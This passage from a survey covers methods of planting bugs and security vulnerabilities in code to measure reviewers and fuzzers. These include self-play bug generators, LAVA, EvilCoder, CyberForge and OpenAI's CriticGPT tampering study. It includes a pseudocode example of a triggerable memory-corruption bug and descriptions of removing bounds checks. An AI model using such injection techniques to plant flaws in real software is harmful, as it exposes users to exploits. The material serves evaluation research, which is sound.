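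The training did add variety. When Chen and colleagues sampled 200 edits per file, 88% of the usable edits from SWE-at-Scale were distinct, compared with 62% from a model without that training that they asked for bugs. This variety matters more than a few points of preference to an experimenter who needs many bugs from a small amount of code.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a tool that searches 130,000 past Java fixes for code that resembles the piece it is about to mutate and puts the closest matches in the prompt as examples. The researchers also trained the models on mutants that behave like real bugs. They then checked whether the tests that expose a real bug also expose the mutants made from the corrected code. The tests did so in 92.6% of cases for SMART, against 32.0% for LLMorpheus. This check compares behaviour without human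 judgement, but it doesn't measure how the code reads.

*WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) costs far more per bug than SWE-smith, whose 50,000 bugs cost about $1,360 in total, or three cents each. It has an agent insert a chosen type of bug into Java code that a particular test already reaches. It reruns that test and returns the result to the agent until the bug shows, then alters the surrounding code in ways that preserve the bug. Its 1,300 cases cost about $16,500, or nearly $13 each.

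### Controlling difficulty through self-play

A set of bugs that every reviewer catches, or that none does, can't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. One way to aim for the middle is to let a second model try each bug. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, train a single model in two roles. As the generator it turns a correct program into a buggy one. As the fixer it receives the task, the buggy program and the output of the failing tests, and makes $K$ separate attempts at a repair. The fix rate $\rho$ is the share of attempts that pass every test. The generator's reward depends on it:

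$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug is invalid} \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.25 \le \rho \le 0.75 \\ -0.2 & \text{if } \rho = 0 \text{ or } \rho = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug is invalid if the program still passes all the tests or no longer runs. The rewards are based on eight attempts per bug.

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Fix rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
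| 2 to 6 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.2 |

Several attempts are necessary because one success or failure is weak evidence of how hard a bug is. If the fixer has an even chance of repairing a bug, it will succeed in two to six of eight attempts 93% of the time, and the generator's average reward will be about 0.93. If the chance is one in ten, the average reward will be about 0.10, because the fixer will usually succeed once or not at all. Choi and colleagues used four attempts, which takes less compute but separates the two bugs less clearly, with average rewards of about 0.85 and 0.21. Four attempts can only give a fix rate of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the reward of zero never occurs.

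Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, instead use a reward that decreases as the fix rate $s$ rises. The bug generator's reward is $1 - 1.8s$ when $s$ is strictly between 0 and 1, and −0.8 when the fixer always or never succeeds. With eight repair attempts, one success would give a reward of 0.775, four would give 0.1 and seven would give −0.575, so the generator does best with bugs that the fixer repairs rarely but not never.

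These rewards may not achieve much. When Wei and colleagues removed the fix rate from the reward and rewarded the generator only for valid bugs, the resulting fixer was almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the generator too little information about why a bug was hard. The instructions mattered more. A plain request for bugs soon produced trivial one-line edits, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Prompting the model to remove substantial pieces of code improved the bugs, and using some prompts to have it reverse changes from the project's history improved them further.

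### What keeps the bugs from turning strange

Tests can show that a program is broken, but not that anyone would plausibly have written it that way. A generator rewarded only on test results can therefore drift towards strange edits of the right difficulty. Choi and colleagues found signs of this in ordinary self-play, where the fixer kept improving on the generator's bugs while its performance on bugs from other sources rose early and then fell. The fall was clearest on bugs that people had helped create.

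The remedy is a reference set of 900 bugs from four sources. Some came from people who altered correct solutions, some from people who edited a model's faulty drafts, and the rest were mistakes that two different models made while trying to solve the tasks. The fixer is trained on these reference bugs part of the time. The generator receives a bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits more closely than its recent edits did on average. To measure resemblance, a separate model converts each edit into a list of numbers, with similar edits getting similar lists, and the program compares a new edit with its five nearest neighbours in the set. The bonus is small so that resemblance can't outweigh the requirement that the bug be valid.

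The reference bugs and the resemblance bonus each did little alone. Ordinary self-play gave an average fix rate of 29.1% across the four sources. Adding the reference bugs to the fixer's practice raised it to 29.5%, adding the resemblance bonus raised it to 30.9%, and using both raised it to 36.1%. Using as few as 50 reference bugs still helped.

The generator therefore depends on a collection of bugs that someone has assembled, and it can be only as realistic as that collection. The people who altered correct solutions were asked to insert bugs that imitated realistic mistakes. An experimenter who wants bugs like those in a particular company's code would do better to build the collection from bugs that company has fixed.

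### Adapting the bugs for reviewers

In all these cases, the model fixing the bug gets help that a reviewer never gets. SWE-smith has a model write a bug report for the fixer, with code that reproduces the failure. Choi and colleagues show the fixer the output of the failing tests, and Wei and colleagues show it the tests that the repair must pass. The fixer therefore starts out knowing that something is wrong and roughly what, while a reviewer sees a proposed change and its description, and the change may well be fine.

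Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 buggy programs that gpt-oss-20b had written by accident. It repaired 17.3% of them when given only the task and the code, and 50.4% when also given the test output. When people had inserted the bugs into correct solutions, it repaired 67.7% with or without the test output. So a fix rate measured with test output is a poor guide to how hard a bug is to find by reading, and it may rank the sources of bugs misleadingly. Repairing without test output is still easier than reviewing in one respect, because the fixer can assume there is a bug.

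To turn such a bug into a review exercise, an experimenter discards the bug report and writes a description of what the change is meant to do. The experimenter also withholds the tests that expose the bug, because a reviewer who could run them would see the failure at once, but keeps them as the oracle. Wei and colleagues do something similar. Their generator weakens the tests that would reveal its bug, to imitate faults that a project's tests miss, and the researchers restore the original tests to judge the repair. In a review exercise, the weakened tests should already be in the starting version of the project, because weakening them in the change itself would give the reviewer an obvious clue.

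The bug also has to be part of a code change that a reviewer can read. A deliberate edit to one function has to go into the new lines of a real change, just as a mutant does. A rewritten function can be presented as a cleanup of old code. FeatAdd's bugs need the least work because the agent was adding a feature, so the change can be described as that feature.

Bugs that arise when a model writes a lot of new code need the most work afterwards. When a model edits one spot on request, the edit shows where the bug is. A failing test shows only that there is a bug somewhere in 4,376 tokens of new code, and a person must trace it to particular lines before anyone can decide whether a reviewer's comment has found it. A change that large may also contain other bugs that no test covers and that are therefore missing from the answer key. Wei and colleagues partly address the problem of locating the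 bug by restoring the changed files one at a time and rejecting the bug unless each restoration makes some failing test pass. This shows that every changed file contributes to the bug.

The self-play reward needs the most caution. An experimenter could easily replace the fixer with a reviewer and reward the generator for bugs that the reviewer catches between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. If that reviewer is also the one under test, its recall will land somewhere in that range whatever its skill, because the generator was trained to write bugs of that difficulty for it. A different reviewer has to set the difficulty, and the set of bugs has to stay fixed while the experimenter compares the other reviewers on it.

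## Injecting security vulnerabilities automatically

A vulnerability is a bug that an outsider can exploit by giving the program chosen input, such as a malformed image or network packet. The methods described so far mostly confirm a bug by finding a test that fails. This works badly for vulnerabilities, because those that reach users have usually passed all of the project's tests. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that the altered program still pass all its tests and that some unusual input trigger the flaw.

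Suppose a program reads a length from a file, rejects it if it is above 256, and then copies that many bytes into a 256-byte buffer. If someone deletes the check, ordinary files still work, but a file that declares a length of 10,000 makes the program write far past the end of the buffer. If an earlier function already rejects lengths above 256, though, deleting the check creates no vulnerability.

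Someone inspecting an edit may be unable to tell whether outside input can reach the flaw it introduces. An experimenter therefore needs to confirm that it can, and the best proof is an input that triggers the flaw. Such an input also shows that the edit is a real bug, whereas a rule-based mutant that survives the tests may be either a real bug or a harmless change.

Before they built LAVA, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues considered creating vulnerabilities by applying simple rules to code. One rule would have replaced a copying function that respects a length limit with one that doesn't. They rejected the idea because they had no easy way to tell which input, if any, would reach the altered code, and because many such edits break the program. When they tried the replacement in bash, a command-line shell, it crashed immediately.

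### How LAVA ties a flaw to the input

LAVA adds memory errors to programs written in C, a language that doesn't check whether a program reads and writes only inside the memory set aside for it. It starts by running the program on a sample file and tracking every byte of the file as it moves through memory, a technique called taint analysis. This shows which bytes of the file each value in the program came from.

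LAVA looks for bytes that the program reads but barely uses. It counts how many of the program's decisions have depended on each byte, and how many steps of calculation separate a value from the original bytes. If both numbers are low, an experimenter can set those bytes to anything without changing the path the program takes. When `file`, a program that identifies file types, read a sample file, it ignored a few bytes that say where a table begins. It also based several decisions on bytes that the format's specification lists as unused, which is why LAVA measures what the program does instead of relying on the specification.

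LAVA then picks a later point in the same run where a wrong value could corrupt memory, such as the destination of a copy. It adds code that carries the unused value to that point and adds it to the destination, but only if the value equals one particular number. A simplified version looks like this:

```
size = bytes 0 to 3 of the file
note = bytes 4 to 7 of the file     # stored, never used again
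...
copy(target, source, size)                                  # original
copy(target + (note == 0x6c617661) * note, source, size)    # with the bug
```

The comparison counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. It is false for almost every file, so the program adds zero and copies the data to the right place. If bytes 4 to 7 hold the chosen number, the destination moves by about 1.8 billion bytes and the program tries to write to memory it doesn't own.

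Finally, LAVA compiles the altered program and runs it on the original file and on a copy with those four bytes changed. It keeps the bug only if the changed file crashes the program in the expected way. The original file never crashed it in the researchers' experiments.

Many attempts fail at this last step. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and the share that worked ranged from 9.6% in bash to 53.2% in readelf, which displays the contents of program files. They estimated from these results that the full set of candidates could produce almost 400,000 working bugs across the four programs.

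In that figure, every pairing of an unused value with a corruption point counts as a separate bug, so many of the 400,000 are near-duplicates. All 400,000 are also in code that ran on the sample file. In readelf, the candidates involved 2 of its 12 source files.

### From LAVA-M to Rode0day

The chosen number makes a LAVA bug hard to find with a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that crash it. Four bytes can hold $2^{32}$ values, about 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that guessed all four bytes at random, a thousand times a second, would need about 50 days on average. If it could tell when each byte was right, it would need only about $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ guesses, or about a second.

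In a first set of 69 bugs, called LAVA-1, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues varied how closely the input had to match a trigger value. A fuzzer given five hours per bug found none of the 12 that required one exact value, but 79% of those that any value in a range of about two million would trigger. A symbolic execution tool, which treats the input as an unknown and solves equations to find a value that leads down a given path, found 8% of the exact-match bugs and 21% of those with the two-million range.

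A second set, LAVA-M, has many exact-match bugs planted at once in four small Linux utilities, and it became a standard test for new fuzzers. NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* publicised the finding that many popular tools caught only 2% of LAVA's bugs, but later results were much higher. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) cited an experiment in which techniques that followed a simple pattern found every bug in LAVA-M.

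One such shortcut is to collect the constants that appear in the compiled program and try them as input. An exact-match bug must contain its own trigger value, so the list includes that value. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for 24 hours with and without the list. AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs without it and 655 with it.

LAVA's developers later designed harder bugs for Rode0day, a recurring contest in which people and tools search programs for newly injected bugs. *Adding diversity and realism to LAVA, a vulnerability addition system* (2018), an MIT master's thesis whose author helped run the contest, describes some of that work. In one newer design, a bug is triggered only when three values from the input satisfy an equation, such as $xy - z = C$ for a fixed number $C$. Bundt and colleagues found that several fuzzers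 triggered a bug of this kind by setting two of the values to 0, or one to 0 and another to 1, which leaves only one unknown.

### Three other ways to inject a vulnerability

*EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2016) inserts vulnerabilities by weakening protection already in the code. It analyzes the source without running it, tracing data backwards from a dangerous operation, such as a copy, to a place where outside input enters. It then disables a random check along the way by, for example, deleting it, moving it to an unrelated path, or raising its limit from 256 to 512. In each of four open-source projects, it found between 22 and 158 distinct pairs of an input source and a dangerous operation, and each pair can be edited in several ways.

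EvilCoder doesn't check that its edits create working vulnerabilities. Pewny and Holz took a version of libpng, an image library, in which the maintainers had fixed a known vulnerability, and showed that their tool could recreate the flaw. This example is evidence that the method can work, but not of how often it does. While developing the tool, Pewny and Holz sometimes found no check to disable because the code was already vulnerable.

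Apocalypse uses symbolic execution to construct its bugs. *PreciseBugCollector* (2023) describes them as diverse, difficult and highly realistic by various metrics. Little independent evidence supports this, since Bundt and colleagues tested only four Apocalypse bugs, all in one program. The fuzzers found all four, but took longer than they did to find typical LAVA bugs.

*Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) describes Bug-Injector, a tool that inserts short templates of known bugs into a program. Each template contains a few lines of faulty code with blanks for variable names, and a condition that must hold for the code to be a bug. Bug-Injector runs the program's tests and records the values of the variables at every statement. It searches the record for a point where the condition held, inserts the template there with the program's own variables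 in the blanks, and reruns the test to confirm that the condition still holds.

| Tool | What it needs | Flaws it makes | Does it prove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | C source code and a sample input | Mainly reads and writes outside the allotted memory | Yes, with an input that crashes the program |
| EvilCoder | C source code | Outside data reaching a dangerous operation unchecked | No |
| Apocalypse | A program it can analyse by symbolic execution | Crashes that need unusual conditions | Yes, with an input that crashes the program |
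| Bug-Injector | C or C++ source code, tests and bug templates | Any type with a template (55 types in one set) | Yes, with a test input that reaches the flaw |

Recall is distorted when injected bugs haven't been proven to be real. If a fifth of EvilCoder's edits turned out to be harmless, a reviewer who caught every real bug would score only 80%. EvilCoder also uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to decide where to put bugs. Kashyap and colleagues point out that this biases tests of other static analysers, because the bugs appear only where that kind of analysis already works.

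Kashyap and colleagues injected bugs into code to measure the recall of two static analysers, Clang Static Analyzer and Infer. These tools are closer to code review than fuzzing is, since they examine code without running it. The researchers took 16 bug templates from the tools' documentation and test files, and checked that at least one of the tools could detect each bug in its original short example. They then injected the templates into two real programs, producing 591 bugs. Clang found 72% in its faster mode and 64% in its more thorough one, and Infer found 46%. The tools missed many bugs in these large programs, although at least one of them had detected the same faulty lines in a short example.

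### Eight fuzzers and 83.5 years of computing

Bundt and colleagues asked whether fuzzers that do well on injected bugs also do well on natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 16 programs from Rode0day and the four LAVA-M utilities. Runs lasted between 24 hours and 28 days and used about 83.5 CPU-years in total.

Across all the experiments, the fuzzers caught 828 of the 978 bugs in the Rode0day programs at least once. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in a single program. LAVA had added that program's bugs without triggering inputs, and they may be impossible to trigger. The median time to find a bug was about one minute for the easier LAVA-M bugs, about four minutes in the easier Rode0day programs, and about three hours in the harder ones.

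Three of the Rode0day programs also contained at least 50 natural bugs that people had already reported publicly. None of the eight fuzzers found any of them.

The researchers acknowledge that this zero overstates the difference. Most of the natural bugs corrupt memory without causing a visible crash, and the fuzzers ran without AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program at the first illegal memory access. At least 17 of the bugs, all in the network traffic viewer tcpdump, appear only with command-line options that the experiment didn't use, so the fuzzers could not have found them. In a separate experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four reported bugs in `file`.

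The easy natural bugs had also probably been found and fixed already, because Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had been testing `file` for years. LAVA's bugs were new, so none had been filtered out this way.

Even so, the injected bugs were in noticeably different places from the natural ones. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's main path as the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. They counted the edges, or jumps from one block of code to another, between the main path and each injected bug. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs lay at most one edge from the main path. In `file`, all the injected bugs did, while two natural bugs that could show up without AddressSanitizer lay at least two functions from the main path.

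This closeness arises because LAVA can place a bug only on a path that a sample input has already taken, which guarantees that an input can reach the bug. A tool that places bugs elsewhere loses that guarantee unless it can find new inputs that reach them. Bundt and colleagues suggest using symbolic execution to find such inputs, but note that many fuzzers use the same technique, so the bugs would again depend on what those fuzzers can do.

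They still think injected bugs are useful for comparing fuzzers, because researchers can make them easily and know exactly how many there are. However, they recommend that researchers stop using LAVA-M and the easier Rode0day programs.

A bug's distance from the main path probably matters less in code review than in fuzzing. A fuzzer has to find an input that satisfies every condition leading to the bug, while a reviewer can open the right file and read the code. A fuzzer may take weeks to reach a missing length check in an obscure function, even if anyone reading that function could see it. The fuzzing results are therefore weak evidence of how hard the same bugs are to spot by reading.

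### Code that gives itself away to a reader

The bugs LAVA actually injects look stranger than the simplified example above. When the unused value isn't available at the point of corruption, LAVA stores it with a function named `lava_set` and retrieves it with `lava_get`. A reviewer could find these bugs by searching the code for "lava", without understanding them.

Changing the names wouldn't hide the bugs for long. The reviewer would still see a value carried across the program for no purpose, compared with an unexplained number and added to a memory address. Natural code rarely contains this pattern, so a person or a language model could learn to look for it after two or three examples. Recall would then measure how well the reviewer recognises the pattern LAVA inserts.

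A tool that doesn't use these clues may be unable to find the same bugs. Kashyap and colleagues ran their two static analysers on the 69 programs in LAVA-1, and neither reported any of the injected overflows. Clang issued a warning at the injected line in 11 programs, but for unrelated reasons, such as a style of address arithmetic that it flags as risky. Checking only the location would have wrongly credited Clang with finding 11 bugs.

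Other injection tools can leave clues too. One of EvilCoder's edits keeps the length check but adds a second condition comparing an unrelated variable with a peculiar constant, so the check never runs. A reader would wonder why the condition was there. EvilCoder can also delete the check or raise its limit. Those edits leave nothing odd to notice, so they are more useful for testing reviewers.

Bug-Injector helps its injected code blend in by using the program's own variables and matching its formatting. But it adds a new operation, and in the example Kashyap and colleagues print from grep, a text-search program, that operation serves no purpose in the surrounding function. The injected code also includes a comment warning of a potential flaw and another recording which test triggers it. An experimenter would have to remove both comments before showing the code to reviewers.

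### CyberForge: small edits by a language model

CyberForge weakens existing checks, as EvilCoder does, and requires an input that triggers each bug, as LAVA does, but a language model writes the edits. Lbath and colleagues built it to produce training material for AI agents that repair vulnerabilities. They started from C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, which supplies build instructions for each project and harnesses, small programs that feed the project input.

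CyberForge has two injection pipelines. The fuzzer-guided one uses OSS-Fuzz's records to list the functions that existing harnesses can reach. It ranks them by features such as whether a function parses input and how close a safety check is to the operation it protects. The language model then makes one small edit that weakens a check. The edit may not add a branch, change a second file or change the protected operation.

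The agentic pipeline also covers code that no harness reaches. To find places to inject a vulnerability, it looks for code that resembles functions with known vulnerabilities, or has several specialist agents explore the project and suggest places. One agent then makes the edit, another traces how outside input could reach the edited code, and another builds the triggering input. If a step fails, the system tries again with the error as feedback.

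As a final check, both pipelines require that the altered program pass all the project's tests and that the triggering input expose the flaw in the altered program but not in the original. The agentic pipeline also checks that the error has the expected type and location, so that an unrelated crash doesn't count.

Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 (about 6%) passed. Those 1,034 cover 80 projects and 63 types of weakness, and each cost about 25 cents in electricity to generate.

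Lbath and colleagues also tested the agentic pipeline without its tracing and retry steps. The edited program compiled and passed its tests in 68.2% of attempts, so the edit could have added a hidden vulnerability, but none of those attempts came with a working input to trigger it. The full pipeline produced a working triggering input in 7.5% of attempts.

Some of the rejected edits may have been real vulnerabilities that the agent couldn't write an input to trigger. The final collection therefore favours flaws that are easy to trigger, and a reviewer's recall on it may not carry over to harder ones. Keeping the unproven edits would be worse, because nobody would know how many of them were bugs.

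The accepted edits are small, with a median of two changed lines, and 1,025 of the 1,034 affect a single file. One is in Guetzli, Google's program for compressing JPEG images. A JPEG file consists of segments, each of which records its length. Guetzli checks that the format allows this length and that the file contains that much data. CyberForge removed the second check, so a segment's recorded length can exceed the data available and make the program read past the end of the file's contents. The edited code has no odd names or constants, and the remaining check makes it look carefully written.

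To test whether their edits resemble real ones, Lbath and colleagues compared them with 300 real vulnerabilities. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x \lvert F(x) - G(x) \rvert$$

When the measure is the number of functions an edit touches, $F(x)$ is the share of injected edits that touch at most $x$ functions, and $G(x)$ is the corresponding share of real edits. A distance of 0 means the distributions match, and 1 means they don't overlap. Collections of real vulnerabilities also differ from each other, so the researchers measured the distance between two of them as a baseline.

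| What they counted | Injected against real | Real against real |
|---|---|---|
| Functions changed | 0.165 | 0.190 |
| Files changed | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Separate blocks of changed lines | 0.243 | 0.205 |

Of the three measures, only the number of functions falls within the baseline. Lbath and colleagues give this result in their main text when they call the vulnerabilities near-realistic. The other two suggest that the injected edits are somewhat more confined than real ones. None of them measures whether a reader would find the code natural. In an earlier plan for the project, *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Lbath (2026) proposed an agent to reject implausible edits and an audit by human experts. Such an audit would be more useful than these measures to anyone who wants to test reviewers.

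Like mutants, CyberForge's edits must be part of a larger change before anyone reviews them. An experimenter can start from the change that first added the function and leave out the check, so the reviewer sees new code whose author seems to have forgotten the check. The experimenter then has to rerun the triggering input and the project's tests on that version.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used injected vulnerabilities in its AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest that ended in August 2025. The organisers put vulnerabilities into widely used open-source projects, and seven finalist teams entered automated systems that had to find and repair them without human help. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) notes that security experts devised the flaws for DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge.

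According to DARPA, the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the injected vulnerabilities, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. No single system can have had a higher recall than all seven combined. Many of the systems ran the code as well as reading it, so the result is weak evidence of what a reviewer would catch by reading alone.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers hadn't planted. A scorer using only the list of injected flaws would have marked them all as false alarms.

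## People tampering with model-written code to train and test critics

A crashing input proves that an injected vulnerability is real, and a failing test does the same for an ordinary bug. Most code that people ask AI assistants to write comes with neither, so OpenAI's researchers paid people to insert bugs into such code and record them. They called this tampering and used the results to train and test critics, which are language models that point out faults in an answer.

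### Planted flaws in summaries

Two years earlier, researchers at the company had tried a similar approach on text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws. Paid workers read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Each question had three summaries. A model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. In half the cases the worker also saw up to eight critiques by a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

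Workers with this help wrote about 50% more criticisms and found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for workers without help. But people who see a list of suggestions may accept bad ones, and the number of criticisms doesn't show whether the complaints were valid or misleading.

The planted flaws avoided that difficulty. Each person who wrote a misleading summary also recorded its flaw, and later checked whether the other workers had found it. Workers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the model's critiques. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error. The help very probably made a difference, but its size is uncertain. The same people judged the workers' other criticisms and considered 71% of them valid with help and 73% without, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the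 rest.

The 27% is recall, so unaided readers missed nearly three in four of the deliberately hidden flaws. However, these flaws were in summaries, and the readers could not run anything.

### From a ChatGPT answer to a known bug

In June 2024 McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family of models. Their material came from the data that OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and took the largest block of code from each. A contractor then worked through four steps:

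1. Edit the code to insert one or more subtle bugs.
2. Describe each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code.
3. Check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. Rate three critiques by models, along with a reference critique made from the contractor's own descriptions.

Suppose a user asks for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. A correct answer compares the folders in the file's path. A contractor could replace that comparison with a check that the path starts with the characters "/safedir". The function would still work on ordinary requests, but it would also open files in a folder called `/safedir2`, which the contractor would record as the bug. ChatGPT made this mistake on its own when the researchers gave it such a request. CriticGPT caught it but also raised other objections, such as that the function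 opened files only for reading, and the researchers say it overstated how serious these were.

The third step makes the bugs harder to find. OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly, but the researchers noticed that the bugs became subtler, both for themselves and for the critics. The rule is fairly lenient. If a critic catches a particular bug with probability $c$ on each attempt, the chance that it misses at least once in three attempts is

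$$1 - c^3$$

A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of passing the check. That chance falls to 27% for a bug the critic catches 90% of the time, and to 3% for one it catches 99% of the time. The check therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses.

The filter also affects any comparison between critics. The contractors first checked their bugs against ChatGPT and later against an early CriticGPT, so the collection contains fewer bugs that are easy for those models to catch, and their recall will be somewhat lower than on an unfiltered set. The human reviewers in the study weren't part of the filter, so the filter can't be the reason the models beat them.

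McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for tampering with code rather than having critics review ChatGPT's unmodified answers and asking contractors which critiques they prefer. Preferences depend partly on style, so they can overstate how good a critic is. Contractors may be unable to check an obscure claim in a critique. They may also fail to notice an important bug that the critiques missed. Many answers contain no serious bug, so critiques of them provide little to learn from.

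With a known bug in the code, a contractor can see at once which critiques name it. The bug is also in the kind of code the critic will have to review, unlike bugs in a ready-made collection from other software. The contractor's record of bugs may be incomplete, though, because the answer can still contain ChatGPT's own mistakes. A critic that finds one of those gets no credit on the question about the inserted bug.

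### Rating a critique

Contractors answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "unsure". A single score would not distinguish a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim from one that makes two trivial points, both correct.

| Question | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critique name the particular bug described? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
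| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | It misses some | It mentions them all |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

Contractors answered the first question, which the researchers call critique-bug inclusion, separately for each inserted bug. Of the six questions, it comes closest to measuring recall. Contractors could see the recorded description of the bug, and pairs of contractors agreed on this question more often than on any other. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the critiques concerned ordinary low-rated answers, but they agreed substantially more when the code had an inserted bug with a description.

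Contractors compared four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers looked at which critique scored higher instead of relying on the numbers themselves, because a person's ratings are more consistent within one comparison than from one task to the next. They summarised the results as Elo scores, the system that chess uses to rank players. If two critics have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a contractor prefers a critique from A is

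$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 91 points corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons, and a lead of 241 points to winning 80%.

During training data collection, contractors rated both their own reference critiques and the models' critiques, and they gave their own critiques higher marks than independent raters did. They still occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own. For the evaluation, OpenAI made sure that no contractor rated a critique they had written.

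### Training the critic and searching for better critiques

McAleese and colleagues trained the critic with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that had produced ChatGPT. The reward model learned from contractors' overall ratings of critiques. The critic was trained with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much it can change in one update. Most of the training data was tampered code, with some unmodified answers mixed in.

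The reward was based on the overall rating, not on critique-bug inclusion. The critic therefore benefited from naming the inserted bug only to the extent that contractors, who knew what the bug was, preferred critiques that named it.

The researchers then added a search that runs each time the critic reviews an answer. CriticGPT writes its critiques as a series of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The search, called Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the model keep adding quotations:

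1. Make the model start a critique by quoting part of the code, and generate four versions.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Force each of those two to add another quotation and comment, generating four continuations of each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds in total.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, which gives

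$$4 \times (2 \times 3 + 1) = 28$$

The search then picks one of the 28 by adding a bonus for length to the reward model's score:

$$\text{score} = \text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of quotations}$$

The setting $\lambda$ trades recall against false alarms. If one critique has a reward of 1.0 and two quotations, and another has a reward of 0.7 and four, the short critique scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.1, by 1.2 to 1.1. The long one scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.2, by 1.5 to 1.4. The researchers tried four settings, at which CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four and five quotations. The longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more spurious ones. Anyone using the critic can adjust this balance without retraining it. The researchers say they don't know which setting would be best for collecting training data, because finding out would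 require a separate round of data collection and training for each one. Their main results use the setting that averaged four quotations.

### Critics against paid reviewers

To compare the critics with people, OpenAI had contractors review the same tampered answers. The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer.

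CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, and both caught substantially more than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The researchers estimated that a model without that training would need about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to catch as many bugs as CriticGPT, though they got that figure by extending a trend well beyond the models they tested.

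McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people did worse. The first reason they give is that the critiques were short, since contractors without help made fewer comments. They then cite missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some people could outperform the models, and claim only that these contractors are typical of the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. The comparison also dates from 2024 and used models of that generation.

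On natural bugs, contractors raised far fewer false alarms (nitpicks and invented problems) than the models did, and CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT. To see whether working together helped, the researchers gave contractors a critique written by CriticGPT that they could edit. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. These teams covered about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT alone, and their rate of false alarms fell between those of contractors alone and CriticGPT alone.

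The results are less striking on natural bugs, all of which a contractor had already caught, than on inserted bugs. Each row of the table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the first critique, counting a tie as half a win. The ranges are 69% confidence intervals, or roughly one standard error on each side.

| Comparison on natural bugs | First critique preferred | Range |
|---|---|---|
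| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 |

All three figures are well above 50%, but they measure preference, not recall. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted critique. It doesn't mean that assisted reviewers caught 60% of the bugs, or 60% more bugs than unassisted reviewers.

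Both main test sets contain only answers with a known bug. They show how often a critic raises false alarms when reviewing faulty code, but not how often it would do so when reviewing correct code. In ordinary use, a reviewer would mostly see correct code.

### What training on inserted bugs left out

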